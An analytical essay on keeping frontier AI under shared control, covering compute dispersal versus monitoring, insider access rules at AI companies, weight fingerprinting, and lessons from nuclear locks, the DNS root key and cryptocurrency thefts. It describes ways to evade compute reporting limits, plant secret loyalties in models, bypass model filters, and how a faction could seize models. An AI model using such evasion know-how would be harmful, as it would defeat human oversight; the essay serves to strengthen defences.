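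Reliability also makes shared control harder. Engineers design these systems to survive the loss of chips or whole sites, and some newer versions start the next round once enough sites have reported. If one of nine equal partners withdraws in protest, the others lose a ninth of the computing power and carry on. A partner has a veto only if the designers require its approval, for example by requiring its signature before each round.

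### Dispersal against monitoring

When computing power is spread across many sites, no group can take control of all of it by seizing a single building. If the sites have several owners, the others can also see that one has been seized while they still have the means to respond. Kryś and colleagues also see decentralised AI as a possible counterweight to the largest companies, since people could own capable models collectively.

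The same methods make dangerous training harder to find and stop. Inspectors can now look for buildings with large power supplies, but a developer could avoid detection this way by dividing a run among many small sites. Rahman concludes that small clusters below every proposed reporting limit could together exceed the legal thresholds for large training runs, although at a much higher cost. Kryś and colleagues add that a cloud company would see only its own part of such a run and would need information from its competitors to recognise the whole.

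Stopping the run could be harder still. In a fully decentralised network, the machines would coordinate among themselves and replace any that failed, leaving no operator to arrest and no central server to unplug. Nobody had built a network that decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Most networks still had either one server that combined the updates or one organisation that assigned the work.

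Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, so he would gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres rather than spread them out. He warns that once chips have spread widely, governments might never be able to collect them. But someone who mainly fears a coup would see a government with the power to locate and consolidate every cluster as a danger in itself.

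The conflict is less severe if the sites are large and publicly known. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks average about 160 megawatts each for computing equipment, and outsiders found and measured them using public evidence. Dividing frontier AI among 20 such sites would not hide it. Rahman thinks that internet monitoring would probably fail to expose secret networks, but that chip registers, whistleblower rewards and inspections could work well together. A would-be dictator could also use a register to find the sites and send soldiers to them, so several independent bodies should hold it and be able to see who consults it.

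Spreading chips across more sites does not necessarily add owners, and chips can change owners without moving. If Google sold half of its chips to five independent companies and left every machine where it was, no faction at Google could use that half without outside help. Soldiers could still seize a building, and a government could still put pressure on all the owners within its borders. Protection against both a faction within a company and one within a government or army requires separate owners at separate sites, with some of them in other countries.

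Placing chips abroad exposes them to foreign wars. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, strikes hit data centres in the Gulf. A strike doesn't transfer computing power to anyone, but it can still help a faction that controls the surviving sites. If half of a project's chips were abroad as a check on the government that held the other half, destroying them would leave that government with all the working chips. The partners would be safer with several foreign sites in different regions, so that one war could not disable them all.

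## Access controls inside AI companies

The rules each AI company sets for its own staff are currently the main protection for frontier model weights, since nobody yet runs a frontier model on sealed chips under keys split among governments. Almost all public knowledge of these rules comes from the companies, which withhold details that might help a thief.

### How an employee gets to the weights

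At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic described this system in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the safeguards it applies to models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

A two-person access rule is a k-of-n rule with k equal to two, and it gets weaker as more employees are able to request or approve access. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of the others. With 10 such employees, the chance that at least two are willing is 0.4 percent. With 100, it is 26 percent. The rule also depends on the second person being free to refuse, and an engineer may not feel free to refuse a request from their manager.

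Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025. Such limits don't stop someone from using the weights inside the company's systems, as a faction within the company probably would.

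A February 2026 risk report by Anthropic lists ten controls. Staff computers run only approved software, only company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and administrators must log in again every hour. Software searches a central log for unusual activity. According to the 2025 report, some changes to security code need extra reviewers, and named teams are responsible for the most sensitive parts. Anthropic also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. This saves time but would be a weak point if someone had tampered with Claude. The company acknowledged in 2025 that it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to reduce.

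OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) reports that more than one person must approve access to the storage that holds sensitive weights, and that the company's research systems can send data only to approved internet addresses.

### Whom the controls leave out

ASL-3 does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Everyone who can use the two-person procedure is therefore outside the threat model. Until May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026).

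Under this definition, a chief executive who can request access is a sophisticated insider. The controls do cover a chief executive who cannot, as a basic insider, but only as one more person trying to log in. They don't account for the fact that the people who approve requests work for the chief executive.

Anthropic thinks that AI companies will eventually have to guard against their own leaders. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate the work of whole research teams, developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone, including the chief executive. It recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to follow the recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's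 RSP v3.0* points out that the previous policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as commitments.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The assessment needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, passes on the criticism that unless another body has a veto, the chief executive and the officer can decide whatever they want, regardless of the reports' findings. Anthropic does promise to give the unredacted reports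 to at least 200 employees, who can then see what their leaders knew.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, whichever state runs them, and Anthropic does not single out the US government as a possible attacker. Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer national-security requests. It runs on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds for users with security clearances, and in February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. The agencies may keep their own logs, but that would leave oversight within the government.

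The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do not name senior executives or the US government as threats either.

ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate spies, and the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include spies at the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude on their own clouds. Anthropic requires its hosts to have equivalent protections, including approval before anyone gets access, so it relies on them to police their own staff.

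### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft gave companies and governments a common scale for comparing protections. It sorts attackers into five classes by the skill, money and time they can put into one operation. A company reaches a given security level when it can probably stop attackers of the matching class. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), explains that the researchers estimated how feasible each method of attack was for each class.

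| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

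The scale ranks attackers by their resources, so a chief executive does not fit on it. Level 3 groups insiders with criminal gangs, which makes more sense for an employee who steals a file than for someone who can rewrite the access policy or dismiss the head of security without spending anything. A company could score well on this scale even if its chief executive could still change the rules.

Developers now use the levels to set their own goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's policy also names level 4 for full automation of AI research, but only in its recommendations for the industry. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies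 can adopt.

In the talk *Security*, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers had just about finished level 2 and were working towards level 3, and added that nobody states this publicly. If the guess is right, most developers could not yet reliably stop the kind of insider RAND had in mind, let alone an executive.

### Rules for the people in charge

In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider senior executives the most serious threat, so they recommend security measures that are meant to work against executives too. They want all use of models that haven't been trained to refuse requests to go through an interface that records it, or to require permission from several people. Better still, a company could avoid making such models.

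Keeping a model's refusals in place would be difficult because researchers constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further for some purpose), and any fine-tuning could remove the refusals. Banning unapproved fine-tuning would slow a company's research. Davidson and colleagues do not have a solution and call for more work on the problem.

To guard against secret loyalties, the report recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI systems do most of the work, and that several people review all the code. If one team chose the training data and another tested the finished model, an executive who wanted to plant a loyalty through the data would have to win over the first team and hope that the second missed the result. But both teams work for the same chief executive, so the separation would be stronger if the testers worked for someone else.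 The report also recommends that independent auditors look for secret loyalties.

Executives could remove all these measures. Davidson and colleagues expect the ones that take up the least of researchers' time to last longest, because a leader would find it harder to justify dropping them.

### Checking whether anyone has altered the weights

Another recommendation is to take a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces 64 digits in base 16. Its output for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a trillion would alter the fingerprint just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

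A company can give copies of the model file's fingerprint to its board, an outside auditor and a court. Before anyone loads the model, a computer recalculates the fingerprint from the stored file and compares it with those copies. If they differ, somebody has changed the file or a disk has damaged it. The fingerprint cannot show which weights changed or how the change affects the model.

The company needs to keep copies of the fingerprint in several places, because a person who could edit both the weights and the only record could alter the weights and replace the fingerprint to match. Unlike the weights, the fingerprint can be shared widely, because a thief cannot rebuild the model from it.

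The fingerprint check cannot detect changes made to the model before the company took the fingerprint. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty during training would give the board the fingerprint of the altered model, and that model would pass every later check. The check also cannot detect copying, because the weights still match the fingerprint if a faction takes them and runs them unchanged on its own chips.

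Safeguards can also be separate from the weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 has more classifiers, programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. The two models therefore have the same fingerprint, and switching off the extra classifiers would not change it, even if an insider did so. Fine-tuning, by contrast, gives every approved variant a new fingerprint. Somebody has to keep a list of the legitimate fingerprints, and whoever controls that list can add to it.

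A matching file on a disk also does not prove that the servers are running it. Attackers might modify a model after training to serve their own goals, as Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a prototype that checks whether its systems' answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype would make it harder to swap the model secretly, but Anthropic's own staff run it. Confidential computing can give similar proof to outsiders.

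Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Such records could expose an executive's plot only if the executive could not edit them or decide who reads the AI's warnings.

### What intruders reached in 2026

In 2026, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They worked for companies that label training data, and they exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to the model without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from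 an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and did not reach customer data or the core networks. Two-person approval protects the weights file, but it does not apply to someone who uses the model through an ordinary interface.

### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside reviewers mostly worked from documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report this way. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers who work this way depend on the company to tell them what information exists.

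By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. Reviewers can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

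The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank, remove its managers or close it. The evaluators, who are there at the companies' invitation, can inspect and publish, but neither company has announced giving them a key to the weights, a vote on training or release, or the power to stop a model.

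Outside evaluators could make a secret plot riskier, because executives would have to hide it from people whose pay and careers do not depend on the company. Expelling the evaluators would alert everyone outside the company. Evaluators would help most against a plot that took months, such as planting a secret loyalty in a model. A faction that needed only a few days could probably finish before the evaluators published anything.

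Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had made important suggestions for improving the first design of its ASL-3 controls. But no company has published a test in which the attacker is the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues recommend an exercise that could be adapted for this, in which a designated team tries to get a model without safeguards and to plant a secret loyalty in a model, under conditions as realistic as possible. The team would need the chief executive's account and authority. It could then ask an engineer to approve an unjustified request, order the security staff to lower the number of approvals required, or ask a cloud company for a copy of the weights. The board would have to authorise the exercise without warning the staff, since an engineer who knew it was a test would find it much easier to refuse. The board's own power over a chief executive is also uncertain.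 When OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave.

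## Long experience with shared control: nuclear weapons, the internet's root key and cryptocurrency

No AI company has shown that its staff would refuse an improper order from its chief executive. Armed forces, internet engineers and cryptocurrency firms have worked under two-key and k-of-n rules for much longer, and some of those rules were in force during a coup, a pandemic or a theft of more than a billion dollars.

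### Nuclear locks

The American armed forces' two-person rule requires at least two screened and certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls the rule the most important part of procedural security. AI companies could also require both people to understand the task, because an engineer who approves a colleague's request for model weights without understanding it adds little protection.

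Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews need a code from outside the crew, so two officers cannot start a war on their own even if they both agree to. Some weapons damage their own critical parts when they detect tampering, much as the proposed sealed AI chips would.

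The locks on American nuclear weapons were a response to a problem with shared custody. Around 1960, American inspectors touring NATO bases found a foreign pilot in an aircraft carrying working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and the weapons scientist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

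Commanders resisted the locks at first because a lost code could stop a weapon from working in a war. They came to accept the locks partly because locked weapons were safer to spread over many bases in a crisis, since the army kept control of them. Similarly, an AI developer could store encrypted weights in several countries with much less worry if no single host could decrypt them.

Installing the locks took more than a decade. President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962, but when two NATO members clashed in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the weapons there still had none. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the codes at its missile silos set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

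No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many people have seriously tried. The American system also addresses a narrower problem than the one AI raises. According to the Department of Defense, the President is the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, so the locks and the requirement for a second person exist to ensure that only the President's decision is carried out. An AI company that copied the whole system would be well protected against its engineers but hardly protected against its chief executive.

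### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States divided authority over the Thor, a nuclear missile with a range of 1,500 miles. The Royal Air Force operated 60 of them in England between 1959 and 1963, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how each government sent its orders through its own chain of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

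Formally this was a 2-of-2 rule with equal vetoes, but the British veto was stronger in practice because British crews ran the sites and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have launched a missile against British wishes, but perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed one without American consent, since the Thors never had coded locks. In 1960, a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole. Engineers corrected the fault on all the missiles, but another officer recalled that the crews made a game of looking for ways around the second key.

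A data centre abroad could have the same imbalance. If the host country supplies the guards and technicians and the other partner sends one official with a key, the official's veto works only as long as the hosts respect it. The veto would be stronger if the key stayed in another country, where the hosts could not reach it.

The Thors also show how the need for speed can weaken a safeguard. Planners first intended to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the Americans much firmer control. Preparing a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, instead of the 15 minutes needed with the warhead already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to fit the warheads permanently, although the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep them separate. An American official was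 told that after this change, the Americans' only real control left was possession of one of the keys.

Keeping a model's weights encrypted until keyholders approve each start is like storing a warhead far from its missile. An AI company with paying customers will want the weights loaded and ready to run at all times, and so will a government that fears an attack.

### A nuclear test during a revolt

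In April 1961, French scientists and soldiers at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, were preparing their country's fourth nuclear test when four generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. The base reported to Paris for its tests and to a regional command for its defence, and it depended on Algiers for supplies. *A "Nuclear Coup"?* (Tertrais, 2013) reconstructs what happened to the device.

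The base at Reggan had been planning the test for 1 May. On 22 April, within hours of learning of the revolt, President de Gaulle decided to bring it forward. General Challe, one of the rebels, telephoned General Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him to keep his "little bomb" for them. The commander of the Sahara region joined the rebels and told the base to obey Challe. Thiry hesitated for about a day. He exploded the device at dawn on 25 April, in bad weather, and it released about one kiloton of energy instead of the expected 6 to 18. The rebel generals had given up four hours earlier, but nobody at the base knew.

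Historians and analysts disagree about why France hurried. In the best-known version, the French government destroyed the device to keep it from the rebels. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces this story to a two-page account from 1968 by Donald Brennan, who relied mostly on one unnamed participant. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins concluded in a 2008 book that this had never happened. By 2013 he had written a whole book about the episode, and RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) allows that the generals could conceivably have ended up with a nuclear device.

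Tertrais takes a position between these two. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle said that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that if de Gaulle had feared a capture, he would have had the device destroyed at once. Instead, the base waited for dawn, as it did for every test, and went ahead with a planned military exercise. But people at the base worried that the rebels might use the device for blackmail, and this helped persuade Thiry not to wait any longer. This explanation fits the evidence best, because the president and the men at the base may well have had different reasons.

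The rebels would have found the device hard to use. Its core and its explosives were in separate stores 200 to 300 metres apart, and the machinery for assembling them was in the test tower about 50 kilometres away. This separation would have delayed the rebels, as storing model weights and keys in different places would delay anyone trying to seize them. Tertrais thinks the rebels' best plan would have been to leave the base alone and win the coup, after which the base's troops would have come under their command anyway. Any scheme that keeps all its keyholders in one country has the same serious weakness, because a faction that takes power there can appoint the people who apply the scheme's rules.

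Thiry hesitated partly because two sets of superiors gave him opposite orders. The manager of an AI data centre could face the same problem if a company's board and its chief executive each claimed to be in charge. Written rules should establish in advance whose orders count and what the manager must do when orders conflict. A sensible default would be to shut the data centre down until enough keyholders have confirmed an order.

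France could also remove the prize by setting it off. Destroying one copy of a model's weights removes nothing if a faction has another.

### The Soviet briefcases

The Soviet Union had three portable terminals for authorising a nuclear strike, known as nuclear briefcases. President Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one. When senior officials tried to take power in August 1991, they confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and cut off the officers who looked after his briefcase. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the evidence prosecutors later collected from those officers.

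On the second day of the coup, the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow. They obeyed and took the terminal with them, its memory erased. The colonel responsible for the system testified that without the president's terminal, the whole command system was disabled. Operators in Moscow then deactivated the other two briefcases. There is no evidence that the plotters' acting president ever received one. Tsypkin also cites well-informed sources who say that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters.

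This was fortunate, because the defence minister was one of the plotters. Tsypkin counts the chief of the General Staff as a supporter too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction soon after the coup saying that nobody had established this. If he did support the coup, the plotters had two of the three briefcases and had captured the third. A 2-of-3 rule based on those offices would have given them control.

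The arsenal itself was not disabled. A senior Soviet official said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The colonel's testimony is consistent with this if he meant the normal launch route and the General Staff had a separate one for emergencies. Emergency routes are also common in computing, where administrators keep a special account for when the usual approvals fail. A faction would look for that account first, so the account needs as many independent keyholders as the normal route.

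In Tsypkin's view, the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one group to seize the strategic weapons, but the weakness was political. The KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the president's telephone lines and the gates of his house, and the officers with the briefcase accepted its orders. Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about nuclear control two weeks later and, according to the National Security Archive (2021), was not reassured. Keyholders for an AI model would need communications that neither the company nor the government could cut, and the system should treat an unreachable keyholder as having refused.

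Neither coup was a hard test of nuclear custody, because both collapsed within about three days and a nuclear weapon is of little practical use to people trying to control their own capital. A faction with a frontier model, by contrast, could use it within the first hour for propaganda, surveillance or cyberattacks.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010, digital signatures have allowed computers to check that nobody has forged these addresses, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its subsidiary PTI.

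The root key is kept inside tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network. The devices can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains. One site is in El Segundo, California, and a complete replica is in Culpeper, Virginia. To use the key, people with different roles must each open one barrier. The table is based on IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

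| Barrier | Who can open it |
|---|---|
| Ceremony room and safe room | The ceremony administrator and an internal witness together |
| Safe with the signing devices | The first safe controller |
| Safe with the deposit boxes | The second safe controller |
| Each deposit box | The administrator and one outside officer, with a key each |
| A signing device | Smart cards from any three of the site's seven officers |

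ICANN and PTI appoint the administrators, witnesses and safe controllers. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who may not be directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that publishes the root's records. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key. If all the signing devices failed, five of the seven could rebuild that key, which ICANN could use to decrypt its backups.

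Signing needs three of seven keyholders, and recovery needs five of seven. If each holder were independently unavailable 20 percent of the time, signing would fail about 0.5 percent of the time and recovery about 15 percent. The designers made the routine action easy because users everywhere would suffer if it stopped, and made the rare, riskier action harder. AI keyholders could likewise set a moderate threshold for continuing to run an approved model and a higher one for copying its weights.

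#### Where the keyholders are

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers and seven recovery holders from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Iceland and China. No two officers at the same site are from the same country, so no government could get three officers for one site by arresting people at home. In *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, ICANN says it spreads the officers around the world to reduce risk.

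But the officers take home only a metal key to a deposit box. The smart cards stay in the safe, and both sites are in the United States. When ICANN planned for the pandemic, one option was to drill the boxes open. Soldiers or police who occupied the California site could do the same and get both the cards and the devices. The arrangement therefore protects the root key well against a few dishonest employees but much less well against the American government. Keyholders for AI weights would need to take the cryptographic share itself out of the country, as the recovery holders do.

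#### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, the lock on one of the safes failed while technicians were replacing it. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, recounts how a locksmith spent two days drilling the safe open. Three officers could stay, exactly the number required, and they held the ceremony three days late. Nobody using the internet noticed, because each ceremony produces signatures for the following quarter. ICANN could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia.

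Two months later, none of the usual remedies worked, because the pandemic had stopped nearly all the officers from travelling. The existing signatures would have run out at the start of July. The ceremony went ahead in California with a few staff standing in for four officers, who had sent in their deposit-box keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). To avoid repeating this every few months, the staff produced signatures for nine months instead of three, which Domain Incite (2020) calculated would last until the end of March 2021.

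ICANN did this openly, after its board passed a resolution, and there is no sign that anybody abused it. But for that one ceremony, its staff had every key needed to use the root key. Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a public mailing list that opening the boxes without the officers would shatter confidence in the whole model.

For AI, an emergency exception like this would be the part of the rules most attractive to a faction. A president who declared a state of emergency could argue that the keyholders could not meet, that officials should hold their keys, and that permissions should last nine months instead of three. Letting keyholders sign remotely would remove the need for such an exception. If the rules must allow one, it should be short and require consent from people the emergency does not affect.

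### Two cryptocurrency thefts

Cryptocurrency firms rely on k-of-n rules more heavily than almost anyone. Whoever can produce the required signatures can move the money, and no bank can reverse the payment, so thieves constantly attack systems that use these rules. Two of the largest thefts exploited no flaw in the mathematics of signatures.

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin network for players of its game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawing money required signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of them. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the organisation behind a fifth validator allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, attackers broke into Sky Mavis, took over its four validators and used that permission to obtain the fifth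 signature. They stole cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. The company found out six days later, when a customer could not make a withdrawal.

The rule appeared to require a majority of nine independent parties, but one company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine validators and had permission to sign for a fifth. Sky Mavis afterwards raised the threshold to eight. It still controlled four validators, so a thief who broke into the company would also have needed four of the other five. If five keys were enough to release an AI company's weights and the company held four of the nine, it would need to borrow only one more to have sole control. It could easily find a good reason to do so during a busy week, so delegated approvals should expire automatically.

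Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. The money was in a wallet that needed signatures from several people, who signed on separate hardware devices. But they all prepared and checked transactions on the same web page, which was run by an outside supplier called Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page for Bybit alone. It showed the signers, including Bybit's chief executive, a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet that held the money and gave the thieves control. The signers' hardware devices showed the real data, but in a form that was hard to read. American investigators attributed the theft to North Korea.

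A k-of-n rule should be judged by how few organisations, suppliers or officials a faction would have to control to obtain k valid approvals. Several keys held by one organisation therefore count as one key, and several signers who trust the same display count as one signer. Controlling one organisation was enough in both the Ronin and Bybit cases, and in Bybit's case that organisation was a company with no vote.

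The root key ceremony has a simple defence against the trick used on Bybit. Before anyone signs, a Verisign representative can read out the fingerprint of the file Verisign sent, in person or over a speakerphone, and everyone in the room can compare it with the fingerprint of the file they are about to sign. Keyholders for an AI model could check the fingerprint of the weights and the text of the permission in the same way, using software from different suppliers.

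### State data kept abroad

Some governments already keep important data beyond the reach of anyone who seizes their territory. Estonia, which fears both cyberattacks and occupation, signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up what it calls a data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of essential records, such as its population, land and business registers, in a data centre that belongs to the Luxembourg state. If the Estonian government lost its own computers, it could keep operating using these copies.

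International law protects embassies, but it was unclear whether a room of servers with no diplomats would qualify, so the treaty grants the protection directly. Estonia's premises are inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's permission. They are also exempt from search and seizure, so a court in Luxembourg could not order the servers opened for a lawsuit.

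A group of countries could store encrypted weights or key shares in each other's territory on similar terms. A government driven into exile could then still reach its AI models, and a faction at home could not destroy every copy. Immunity from the host's police helps when the danger comes from the host or an invader, but much less in a coup, because Estonia alone controls its data embassy. People who took over the Estonian government could give orders to the embassy's administrators, and the treaty would keep Luxembourg's police out. The host of an AI data embassy should hold its own key, and the treaty should specify what happens when two groups claim to be the guest country's government.

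Luxembourg can still cut off the electricity or the network, regardless of the treaty. This is a weakness for stored records, but countries that each want to be able to stop a shared model could choose such an arrangement deliberately.

### Approving periods instead of uses

A state may never use its nuclear weapons, and the internet's root key comes out of its safe about four times a year, but a frontier model can serve millions of sessions at once. Keyholders cannot approve every request, and if they tried, they would soon approve requests without reading them, so they would have to approve broader permissions instead. A permission could specify the model's fingerprint, the clusters it may run on, the number of chips, the kinds of use and an end date. Copying the weights, retraining the model, removing its refusals or changing the list of keyholders would each need a new approval.

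At each ceremony, the officers who share control of the internet's root key approve a second key, which Verisign then uses for three months to sign the root's records without asking them again. They approve it by producing nine signatures, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter, and each signature is valid for 21 days. Verisign normally receives all nine together. But if a ceremony also produces signatures for later quarters, as in 2020, IANA's current procedure requires PTI to lock the extra ones away until they are needed.

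AI keyholders could extend this idea by signing a quarter's permissions at one meeting and having several independent bodies release them one slot at a time. The keyholders would meet only four times a year, but the bodies holding the unreleased permissions could react much sooner. But with the root key's timings, a faction that seized a cluster would have 11 to 21 days before its last permission expired. The revolts of 1961 and 1991 each lasted about three days, so permissions would have to expire within a day or two to matter in a coup.

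Permissions also leave a gap in oversight between renewals. The officers do not see what Verisign signs with the second key between ceremonies. That risk is tolerable because the root's records are public, so anyone can download them and spot a false entry. But outsiders cannot see what a company or government asks its own model to do. Keyholders would need independent records of how the model was used to make an informed decision about renewing a permission.

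## Government orders to AI companies in 2026

Every keyholder lives under some government, which can order them to approve, refuse or hand over a key. In 2026 the US government gave Anthropic two sets of orders. One punished the company for refusing to drop its limits on military use. The other required it to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company had to block everyone.

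### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners who defend software against attack. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026).

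Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans could lawfully have kept using them. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed available.

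The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but Lutnick's explanation was vaguer. According to Bove (2026), he cited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

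Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list have Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted all controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, nearly 19 days after the letter. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and significant computing power for government testing.

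A single government letter to Anthropic had stopped the use of two models worldwide. Customers could not get round the order through the cloud companies that also offered Fable 5. Anthropic's staff carried out the order, so the government did not have to find any data centres or keys. The order gave the government no weights, keys or machines, so the case is not evidence that it could have taken over a model and run it.

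The approved list may be more worrying than the shutdown. For four days, the Commerce Department decided which organisations could use a model that Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. A president could give his supporters exclusive access to a model without taking its weights, by shutting it down for everybody and then exempting only them.

#### The legal basis

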